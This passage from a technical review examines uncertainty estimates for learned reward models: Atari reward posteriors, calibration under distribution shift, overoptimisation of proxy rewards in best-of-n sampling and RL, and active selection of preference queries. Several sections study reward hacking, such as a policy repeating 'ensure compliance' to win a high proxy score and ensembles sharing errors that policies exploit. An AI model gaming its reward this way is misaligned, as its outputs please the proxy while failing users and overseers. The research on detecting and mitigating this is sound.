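| Space Invaders | −136.8 | 9.0 | −311.9 | 0.8 | 15.6 | −8.6 |

Dropout and Bayesian REX both ranked D above A on every game. However, dropout ranked the do-nothing policy above D on Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, while Bayesian REX ranked it below A on every game except Breakout and Seaquest. The ensemble rejected the do-nothing policy on all five games, but it also ranked D below A on three of them.

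The ensemble succeeded on Breakout by accident, because its reward penalised survival whatever the agent did while alive. Relative to policy A, its mean prediction is −39,338 for doing nothing over 99,994 steps, −5,390 for a trained agent that scored 389 points over 13,762 steps, and −3,169 for another that scored 401 points over 8,780 steps. Each works out at about −0.4 per extra step, so the ensemble gave low predictions to the worst policy and the best ones for the same reason. The Seaquest predictions show a similar pattern, and an agent trained on that reward scored zero.

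The published numbers have other problems. Brown and colleagues subtracted each ensemble member's average for policy A from all its predictions, so every member averages exactly zero on A. A's 0.05-VaR of −119.5 on Beam Rider therefore reflects variation between the 100 games and no disagreement between members, whereas the Bayesian REX bound is computed after averaging over the games. The do-nothing policy also ran for 99,994 steps on Breakout in the ensemble and dropout tests but for 7,000 in the Bayesian REX test.

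The Bayesian REX results give little evidence on whether the posterior's spread grows on unfamiliar play. If the sampled returns are roughly Gaussian, the gap between the mean and the 0.05-VaR is 1.645 standard deviations. For the do-nothing policy, this gives a standard deviation of about 1,010 on Beam Rider, where the bound exposed the policy as poor, and about 990 on Seaquest, where it didn't. The spreads were nearly equal, but the mean reward per step was 0.001 on Beam Rider and 0.025 on Seaquest.

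Games that one of the researchers played by hand gave similar results. On Enduro, the researcher played in four ways, each for 3,325 steps: driving well, alternating between passing cars and falling back, staying beside the last car, and ramming as many cars as possible. The gap between the mean return and the 0.05-VaR was between 351 and 363 for all four. On Beam Rider, good play, bad play, pretending to play and seeking out enemy fire gave gaps of 5.8 to 6.6 over 1,000 steps, with the largest for good play. The mean return ranked the behaviours correctly in both games, but the gap barely changed with how odd the play was. A large uncertain reward common to every step would produce this pattern, and it would cancel in a comparison of two trajectories of equal length.

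### Reward models on unfamiliar text

Only a few papers other than *RewardUQ* examine the spread of language reward models on new inputs. The most recent, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), trained ten reward heads on a shared 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Across several data sets, the variance between the heads' rewards averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. The heads' margins also differed substantially, so constant offsets can't explain all of the disagreement. These results don't establish that the heads disagree more where they are wrong.

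Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of unfamiliar domains in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their model, PURM, outputs the mean and log standard deviation of a Gaussian reward for each response. Training maximises the average of σ(r(A) − r(B)) over both Gaussians. The uncertainty of a response is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of many other responses. PURM measures this overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for distant ones.

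PURM was trained on four preference data sets, and its uncertainty was measured on other material. The average was 0.031 on RewardBench's chat pairs, 0.046 on Chinese text, 0.050 and 0.058 on two sets of mathematics problems, 0.058 on legal questions and 0.065 on Japanese text. The averages outside the chat pairs were 48% to 110% higher than the average on them.

The increase is real, but its meaning is unclear because the overlap depends on the means as well as the standard deviations. Two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means coincide and 0.32 if the means are 3 apart. A Japanese response would look uncertain merely because its mean reward fell in the middle of the range, close to the means of many other responses. The training loss also doesn't make the predicted standard deviation rise on new domains, since that standard deviation describes noise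 in the training labels. Sun and colleagues showed that the uncertainty peaks when half of the training labels are flipped, as a measure of label noise should. They didn't report whether PURM's rankings were worse on the five unfamiliar sets.

Their RewardBench results are easier to interpret. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, where 0.69 is the score for answering 0.5 to everything.

| Category | Accuracy of single model | Single model | Ensemble of five | PURM |
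|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0% | 0.180 | 0.168 | 0.151 |
| Difficult chat | 48.8% | 1.040 | 1.028 | 1.020 |
| Safety | 75.3% | 0.519 | 0.473 | 0.507 |
| Reasoning | 93.8% | 0.383 | 0.358 | 0.354 |

On difficult chat, the models ranked about half of the pairs correctly. Their log loss was much higher than 0.69, the loss from assigning 50% to every pair, so they were confidently wrong on many pairs. Averaging five models reduced the loss by only 0.012. The five must have made largely the same mistakes, so their disagreement could not have revealed them.

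### What general deep learning found

Ovadia and colleagues ran the standard comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift, using images, text and advertising clicks. They blurred, darkened and otherwise corrupted test images in 16 ways at five strengths, and also tested the methods on unrelated data. Every method's accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not ensure good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling was excellent on ordinary test data but soon fell behind other methods as the shift grew.

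Ensembles of ten networks were the most reliable overall, though ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong corruption, so the benefit didn't come from size alone. Full variational inference did best on handwritten digits, but it was hard to train on larger problems.

Last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference, which treat only the last layer as uncertain, performed worse than the plain network on corrupted photographs and on unrelated images. With a small recurrent network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic, they gave more confident wrong answers than the plain network, especially on text from another source. Last-layer variational inference did somewhat better on the advertising data, which has yes-or-no outcomes like comparisons, but in general it didn't improve on the plain network.

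The results of Ovadia and colleagues seem to contradict the theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues that a Bayesian last layer suffices. But the theorem covers inputs extremely far from the training data, whereas a blurred photograph stays within the normal range, and the network may map it to ordinary features. The methods also differ. Ovadia and colleagues didn't test a Laplace approximation, and their last-layer variational method treats the weights as independent, which can make the posterior too narrow. Their results are a reason for caution about Bayesian linear heads, but they aren't conclusive.

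Later work on pretrained models mostly agrees with them about ensembles. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) tested ensembles of three classifiers trained from scratch and ensembles of three fine-tuned from foundation models. Both kinds were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever calibration method the researchers applied afterwards.

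*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is a closer analogue of a reward head on a frozen backbone, because it trains small probes on foundation models for Earth-observation images. Under heavy cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles of probes helped but left a large error. A Gaussian-process head roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at about the same accuracy. But it tripled the ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108, so a developer who chose between heads on familiar data would have rejected it.

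### What a decisive test would contain

A decisive test needs the true preference probability of each test pair. A strong reward model can act as the labeller, which gives exact margins for an artificial judge. Testing against human preferences requires repeated labels for each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared small ensembles of reward models with the fraction of people who voted for each response. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four weak reward models often matched these fractions better than any single deterministic model could. These ensembles represent disagreement between people, but the same vote fractions could be used to test a posterior over one reward function.

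Estimating one pair's probability with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 labels, so 1,000 pairs would need about 100,000, as many as Gleave and Irving's four years of work. Checking the epistemic variance of a group of pairs takes only two labels per pair, because the rate at which labellers agree can be used instead. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a calibration error for distributions over probabilities and applies it to last-layer Laplace approximations, dropout and ensembles of ten small networks. This measure could be adapted to reward models.

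The test pairs should become less like the training comparisons in steps. A sensible sequence could be held-out pairs from the same source, new topics, a new language, responses from a policy trained on the reward, and responses with a planted flaw such as invented citations. Every method should use the same backbone and training comparisons, with several random seeds. Developers should set λ and c on familiar pairs and then keep them fixed, since nobody has labels for the unfamiliar pairs in practice.

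The experiment should test the uncertainty of the margin, computed with the correlation between the two responses' rewards. At each step, the researchers would report how often the 90% interval contains the true preference probability and how wide the interval is. They would also report whether the pairs with the widest intervals have the largest errors, a link that Gleave and Irving found to be weak for ensembles. The comparison should include two simple baselines, a single network with temperature scaling and the distance between a response's features and those of the training responses. A Bayesian method is worth its extra computation only if it beats both.

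A method passes if its intervals widen as the pairs become less like the training comparisons and still contain the true value about 90% of the time. If a method fails only on the planted flaws, the likely cause is the features or the labels, and a better approximation to the last-layer posterior would not fix it.

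## Optimising against an uncertain reward

Optimisation is a harder test of the uncertainty estimates than calibration on a fixed set of responses, because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning select for responses that the reward model overrates. It is also a practical test, since a developer can check directly whether discounting uncertain rewards leads to better responses.

### The proxy and gold set-up

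Running this check with people would take new labels for every optimised policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. A language model wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the better response in each pair. Gao and colleagues fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded its proxy and gold rewards.

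They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the original one. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, suppose we rank all the responses the policy might give to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the best-of-n responses, which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. If responses can tie, this formula is an upper bound.

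Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise and then fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is overoptimisation. By these formulas, the gain in gold reward returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak for best-of-n sampling, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

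KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it to achieve the same change in reward. Within one method, it works well as a budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this budget as a function of the number of comparisons, since the point where the gold reward peaks depends on how well those comparisons determine the proxy. But a single budget counts two departures of the same KL equally, even if the reward model had ample relevant training data for one and none for the other. A reward posterior could in principle distinguish them.

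### When a penalty on uncertainty helps

Gao and colleagues considered a model in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy reward then partly selects for noise, so the gold reward rises by less than the proxy reward does. If the gold reward and the noise are both Gaussian, the gold reward still never falls. A penalty for uncertainty would not help in this model, because it would lower every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy has to be less accurate for some responses than for others.

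Suppose the gold rewards of ordinary responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy's errors on them have standard deviation 0.5. One response in a hundred is strange. The gold rewards of strange responses have mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy's errors on them have standard deviation 3. If we pick the response with the highest proxy reward out of 16, it is nearly always ordinary, and its gold reward averages about 1.5. If we pick from 12,500, it is nearly always strange, with a proxy reward of about 7 and a gold reward of about −0.2.

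If the developer knows the size of the errors and subtracts two standard deviations from each score, the top-scoring of 12,500 responses is an ordinary one more than nine times out of ten, and its average gold reward is above 3. The penalty works because the uncertainty is larger for the responses that the search exploits.

A developer with the correct posterior would not need the penalty. Only a tenth of the variation in strange responses' scores comes from the gold reward, so a strange response that scores 7 has an expected gold reward of −1 + 8 × 1/10 = −0.2. Ranking responses by this expectation does better than the penalised rule. So when a penalty improves the gold reward in an experiment, a likely reason is that the model's mean reward is too high in unfamiliar regions, and the penalty partly corrects this.

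### Laplace-LoRA in best-of-n sampling

Yang and colleagues tested the adapter posterior in this kind of set-up. The policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with a LoRA adapter. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers chose among them using the fitted reward r and its Laplace variance s². They tried two penalised rewards, r − c·s and r − k·s², with a range of values for c and k.

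With the unpenalised MAP reward, the gold reward rose and then began to fall at the largest values of n. With either penalty it held up considerably better, and the penalties mattered most at high KL divergence, where overoptimisation sets in. An ensemble also beat the single model, and an ensemble with a Laplace posterior around each member did better still. (The paper prints the KL formula with a plus sign, which would give 10.4 nats for n = 12,500. The correct sign is a minus.)

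In one of their examples of extreme overoptimisation, the policy was asked to name a company that gives back to its community. It wrote a long passage that repeats "ensure compliance" and "ensure integrity" over and over and names no company. The passage's proxy reward was 7.1 and its gold reward was −0.9.

The variance penalty did slightly better than the standard-deviation penalty, especially at lower KL divergence. This may be because Bradley–Terry comparisons don't determine a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. If uncertainty about this constant adds 25 to the variance of every response's reward, two responses with variances of 1 and 4 from other sources have total variances of 26 and 29. A variance penalty with coefficient k still differs by 3k between them, but a standard-deviation penalty with coefficient c differs by only 0.29c, instead of 1c without the constant.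 The constant doesn't change differences in the variance penalty as long as it is independent of the other errors. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The experiment is encouraging but limited. The proxy was tiny, the paper shows its results as curves without a table, and a developer without a gold reward could not tell which multiplier worked best. The conclusion of the July 2024 version also includes a claim of the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but the reported results cover only best-of-n sampling. Another version limits its conclusion to best-of-n.

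Best-of-n sampling can choose only among responses that the original policy writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step and can reach responses that the original would almost never produce. The best-of-n results therefore don't establish that penalising the posterior's uncertainty works in reinforcement learning. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, cites this line of work and describes that uncertainty as a theoretically grounded penalty for reinforcement learning.

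### Penalties based on ensembles

Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, devised the set-up that Yang and colleagues later used. They trained five proxies on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean of the five
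- the lowest of the five (worst-case optimisation)
- the mean minus k times the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation)

They also flipped 25% of the labels at random in half of their experiments, because human annotators disagree about that often.

In best-of-n sampling with n = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy labels. These percentages probably overstate the benefit, because Coste and colleagues measured them at the end of the search, after the single model had passed its peak. A developer who stopped the single model at its best n would have seen a smaller gap. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy.

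Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two conservative rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (weight η = 0.01). A single reward model needed η = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward, so combining a conservative rule with a small KL penalty worked better than using a strong KL penalty alone.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five ensemble members during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. So the policy drifts towards responses on which the members disagree, and the penalty largely prevents this. After training with the penalty, low variance is weaker evidence of quality, because the policy has learned to produce low-variance responses.

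**Errors the members share.** The gold labels in this set-up contain random flips but no systematic mistakes, which favours ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues used three tasks. Two relied on human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for assistant replies, and the third rewarded summaries for being consistent with their source. They optimised with best-of-n sampling up to n = 64, which is only 3.2 nats, and with PPO at several values of η. They judged the results with a larger reward model. It had been trained on the same data as the other reward models and might share their errors, so they also asked a separate language model which response was better.

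During PPO on the summaries, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's outputs, particularly when η was small. Agreement was lowest between models with different pretraining seeds. Ensembles of five separately pretrained models generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds beat single models. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's rewards was generally worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

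No ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because its members had all learned to reward the same bad habits. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

Ensemble members don't disagree about an error they share, so no rule for combining their scores can correct it. Raising k makes the problem worse in one respect, because it steers the policy away from responses the members score differently and towards responses they all overrate. A Laplace posterior has the same weakness if every reward function to which it gives substantial probability shares the error.

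### Optimism, pessimism and the effective reward

These penalties differ in form, and each has a multiplier that somebody has to choose. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives them from a single formula. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight η gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·e^(r/η). The paper asks which single number, the effective reward, should replace r when r is uncertain. It gives two answers:

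r_eff = +η log E[e^(+r/η)] or r_eff = −η log E[e^(−r/η)],

where E averages over the reward posterior. For a Gaussian posterior with mean m and variance s², these are m + s²/(2η) and m − s²/(2η). With a mean of 2, a variance of 1 and η = 0.5, the effective reward is 3 or 1.

The uncertainty term has a plus sign because of Bayesian averaging under a particular model. The model treats "this response is optimal" as a yes-or-no event with probability proportional to e^(r/η). Averaging that probability over the posterior raises the effective reward of an uncertain response, because e^(r/η) increases more when r is above its mean than it decreases when r is below its mean by the same amount.

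The minus sign comes from an imaginary adversary, who may replace the posterior with a worse distribution but incurs a penalty of η times the KL divergence between the two. In the example, the adversary's best choice is to lower the mean from 2 to 0. The penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the total is again 0 + 1 = 1.

So being Bayesian about the reward does not by itself imply caution. A developer who wants to maximise the posterior average of the usual training objective should use the mean reward of 2, with neither a bonus nor a penalty, because the objective is linear in r. Pessimism is a separate decision, which a developer could justify by fear of a bad outcome or distrust of the posterior mean.

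The pessimistic formula includes the rules of Coste and colleagues as special cases. It approaches the ensemble's mean as η grows and its lowest member as η shrinks to zero. For a Gaussian, it equals the variance penalty with k = 1/(2η). The paper recommends this k as a default instead of a tuned multiplier, and suggests that a Bayesian linear head suits the formula well because its posterior is already Gaussian.

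The paper contains no experiments, and the settings Coste and colleagues used cast doubt on the default. They trained with η = 0.01, for which the formula gives k = 50, but they report k = 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and k = 0.1 for PPO in the runs where they tracked variance. If the members' scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, k = 50 would subtract 4.5 from the mean, or 15 standard deviations. By contrast, the exact formula for a five-member ensemble at η = 0.01 can exceed the lowest member's score by at most η log 5 = 0.016, so it is nearly the same as worst-case optimisation.

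The Gaussian version can also go wrong at larger values of η if the members split into two groups. If eight of ten members score a response 2 and the other two score it −2, then with η = 0.25 the exact formula gives −1.6, while the Gaussian version gives −4.5, far below any member's score. The paper warns about this kind of failure but still recommends the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because such ensembles estimate anything beyond the variance poorly. It also allows a separate factor for the adversary's η, which would make the default reasonable again but adds a factor to tune.

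### Protecting the sign of an update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty differently. Algorithms in the GRPO family draw a group of responses to each prompt and compute each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that flips the sign changes a response's probability in the wrong direction.

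For a linear head, the advantage is A = w·(φ − φ̄), where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the group. The smallest change to w that makes the advantage zero has length

Δ = |A| / ‖φ − φ̄‖.

A response with a small Δ has either a small advantage or unusual features. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error in w that the developer wants to guard against. It sets ε for each batch so that a chosen fraction of the responses have Δ < ε.

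The method gives those responses a negative weight, which reverses their updates. In one set of experiments the fraction was 0.4. The reversal applies to responses both above and below the average. If a response has an advantage of −0.5 and ε‖φ − φ̄‖ is 0.8, its new advantage is +0.3, so the policy becomes more likely to write it. An uncertainty penalty would lower its reward instead. The method therefore discounts uncertain scores from the reward model whether they are above or below average, and does not penalise a response just for being unfamiliar.

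An appendix covers the case where the reward head's weights w have a Laplace posterior with precision matrix H. The advantage is then Gaussian with mean A and standard deviation s = √((φ − φ̄)ᵀH⁻¹(φ − φ̄)), and the probability that A has the wrong sign is the normal tail probability beyond z = |A|/s. Averaging the advantage over the posterior gives A again, so the posterior affects training only if the developer also uses s. Replacing the ball of radius ε around w with an ellipsoid shaped by H turns Δ into z.

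The earlier example with accuracy and politeness shows how much H can matter. After 400 comparisons, the accuracy weight was 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the politeness weight was 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one response beats its group's average by 1 on accuracy alone, and another beats it by 1 on both features. Both have an advantage of 1.08, and Δ differs fairly little between them, at 1.08 for the first and 0.77 for the second. But z is 9.5 for the first and 1.1 for the second, so the sign of the first advantage is practically certain, while the sign of the second has a 14% chance of being wrong. SignCert-PO doesn't account for which directions the comparisons covered, but it also doesn't need the training comparisons, which developers who use somebody else's reward model often don't have.

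The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a gold model preferred the trained policy's response to a human-written one. The Pythia (P) and Qwen2.5 (Q) policies have 1 to 3 billion parameters. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained. AdvPO builds a matrix from the reward model's last-layer features on its training comparisons and optimises against a pessimistic reward. The matrix seems to play much the same role as H.

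| Method | Summaries, P 1B | Q 1.5B | P 2.8B | Q 3B | AlpacaFarm, Q 1.5B | Q 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Unmodified GRPO variant | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
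| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, ordinary training made the policy worse, and SignCert-PO avoided this. It scored highest in five of the six columns, but in three of them its lead over the next method was at most 3 points, about as large as the variation between random seeds. The gains were largest for reward models that were small or trained on few comparisons. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold win rate, which no developer could do in practice. KL regularisation was still necessary, because at η = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

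The ensemble did worse than unmodified training on all four summary tasks, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. But this ensemble had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model to keep the total capacity similar. The summary results suggest that, for a fixed total number of parameters, one larger reward model can work better than several small ones.

AdvPO is the closest thing in the table to a test of a Bayesian linear head in reinforcement learning. It beat unmodified training in four columns, tied in one and lost in one, and took roughly 50% more time per training step. SignCert-PO beat AdvPO in all six columns without using the training comparisons. That is surprising if knowing which directions the comparisons cover is as useful as the accuracy and politeness example implies. The two methods also differ in how they apply their uncertainty, so the table cannot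 show whether H helps. Running SignCert-PO with z in place of Δ would show this, but Ono and colleagues derive that version without reporting a test of it.

Δ was also tested outside its own assumptions, by perturbing all the weights of the reward model rather than only the head. The rank correlation between Δ and how often each advantage kept its sign was 0.72. Responses with a larger Δ also agreed more often with the gold model about the sign. During ordinary training, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% as the policy drifted. With SignCert-PO it stayed at around 60%, so the proxy still ranked about four pairs in ten wrongly.

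*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also reweights GRPO advantages, but takes the uncertainty from conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from the size of the model's errors on a held-out calibration set. The paper reports better calibration and less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three preference data sets. The usual guarantee of conformal prediction requires new inputs to resemble the calibration set, but a policy's responses resemble it less as training continues. Keeping the intervals valid would probably require new labels on the policy's current responses.

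## Choosing which comparisons to label in control and games

Labelling a policy's current behaviour takes people's time, so developers want labels for the pairs that would narrow the reward posterior most. Brown and colleagues added rankings that repaired their Atari posterior, but only after someone had noticed the bad policy. In active learning, a program searches for useful pairs automatically. It scores a pool of unlabelled pairs with an acquisition rule, sends the highest-scoring ones to a labeller, refits the reward model and repeats. In control and games, a pair usually consists of two short clips of equal length, called segments.

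### What each rule computes

Suppose that each reward function k drawn from the posterior, or each ensemble member, predicts with probability pₖ that the labeller will prefer segment A. Let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. Three rules use only these numbers:

- **Variance**, often called disagreement, is the average of (pₖ − p̄)². This is the epistemic variance of the label. Some researchers use a cruder version that counts which segment each member prefers. If a fraction v prefers A, the score is v(1 − v).
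- **Entropy** is H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄), which is highest when p̄ is 0.5. It can be computed from a single fitted network, without a posterior.
- **Expected information gain** is H(p̄) minus the average of H(pₖ). It measures how many bits the answer should provide about which reward function is right. The subtracted term is the noise that would remain in the answer even if the reward function were known.

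The table applies them to four pairs, with two equally plausible reward functions.

| Predictions | Average | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Vote score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.59 and 0.41 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 and 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.08 |

The entropy rule can't distinguish the top two pairs. Both reward functions predict a coin flip for the top pair, so the answer would reveal nothing about which function is right, whereas the answer for the 0.9 and 0.1 pair would nearly settle the question. The vote score is the same for the 0.59 and 0.41 pair as for the 0.9 and 0.1 pair, although the answer for the 0.59 and 0.41 pair provides only 0.02 bits. Variance and information gain mostly agree, but at equal variance, information gain is higher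 for pairs that a labeller would answer consistently. For example, the bottom two pairs have equal variance, but the more predictable one provides over three times as many bits.

Thompson sampling is instead meant to find good behaviour, not to learn the whole reward function. The version for comparisons draws two reward functions from the posterior and finds the best behaviour under each, and the labeller compares the two behaviours. If plausible reward functions disagree only about which of two terrible gaits is worse, comparing those gaits can have a high information gain, but Thompson sampling would almost never select that pair.

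This rule needs complete reward functions, because a mean and a standard deviation for each segment don't show which segments would score highly together. An ensemble of five gives only five draws. Finding the best behaviour under each draw also takes a policy-training run, unless the choice is limited to recorded segments. Cercola and colleagues use a related rule for language models, where the candidates are a short list of responses. They pair the current best response with either a randomly chosen one, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked, or the one whose chance of beating the best has the highest posterior variance.

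### Tests during policy training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained the policy and the reward model at the same time, and took the clips for comparison from the policy's own behaviour. Their reward model was an ensemble of three networks. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions of the preferred clip had the highest variance.

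In an ablation, Christiano and colleagues compared their variance rule with picking pairs at random. They used 700 labels and five runs per task for simulated robots, and 5,500 labels and three runs per game for Atari. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels without error. They report the results as learning curves, without effect sizes. They call the variance rule a crude approximation and say that it made performance worse in some tasks. They would have preferred to choose queries by their expected value of information, meaning how much the answer would improve the outcome. All their runs with human labellers used the variance rule, so they did not compare it with random queries in that setting.

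Collecting all the labels at the start of training had a clearer effect. In this ablation by Christiano and colleagues, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long volleys. Random queries about current behaviour avoided this problem. The savings from better queries were also small at the time, since 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

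In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared more selection rules using PEBBLE, an algorithm that stores all past behaviour and relabels it whenever the reward model changes. The task was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, with 1,000 or 2,000 simulated labels and ten runs per setting. Selecting pairs by variance, computed from three networks, or by entropy worked better than selecting them at random. Choosing pairs that covered the range of behaviour did no better than random and was slower.

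This result is evidence that choosing queries can help, but it doesn't show that a posterior is needed, because the entropy rule uses one network. It also covers only one of the benchmark's four tasks. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement in every experiment, on the grounds that it reliably gave better policies than the other rules Lee and colleagues discuss.

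*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with different objectives, compares random queries with an entropy rule that picks from ten times as many candidates. With the same number of labels, the entropy rule gave only a modest gain, and random queries achieved most of the possible return. Segment length mattered significantly more than which segments were chosen. Christiano and colleagues also found that longer clips were more helpful per comparison, though less helpful per frame. For text, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises similar doubts about active selection.

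### Tests on fixed data sets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) tests two ways of estimating uncertainty in this setting, each with two acquisition rules. The estimates came from an ensemble (seven members by default) or from dropout on the last layer (30 masks by default), and the rules were the vote score and information gain. The experiments started with 5 random pairs on the maze tasks and 50 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, then added 1 or 10 chosen pairs per round. A program supplied error-free labels from the true reward.

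The table gives the average score of the trained policy over three runs. A policy trained on the true reward scores 100, and a random policy scores 0. The last two rows summarise all 16 tasks.

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, votes | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, votes | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
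| HalfCheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot, complete data | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| Tasks where the rule beat random | – | 14 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Median difference from random | – | +7.4 | +1.4 | −5.5 | −3.8 |

Ensembles usually helped, and dropout usually did worse than choosing at random. The dropout result fits the weakness of last-layer dropout, whose spread can vanish for the untested features that most need labels. Ensemble disagreement scored 21 points lower than random queries on merging traffic, although according to the paper's conclusion it beat them on all five tasks in the main comparison.

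The five tasks shown are the informative ones. Shin and colleagues found that on the other 11, replacing every reward with zero or a constant lost little performance, because the algorithm mostly imitates the recorded behaviour. The ensemble vote rule's biggest gain, 72 points, came on HalfCheetah with expert data, where a constant reward gave a better policy than the true reward, so a more accurate reward can't explain that gain.

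An appendix repeats the comparison with a statistic that gives less weight to extreme runs, and leaves out merging traffic. The ensemble vote rule beat random queries on all 15 remaining tasks, but by less than 2.5 points on eight of them. Its lead on the medium maze fell from 14.8 points to 0.8. The benefit seems consistent but often small.

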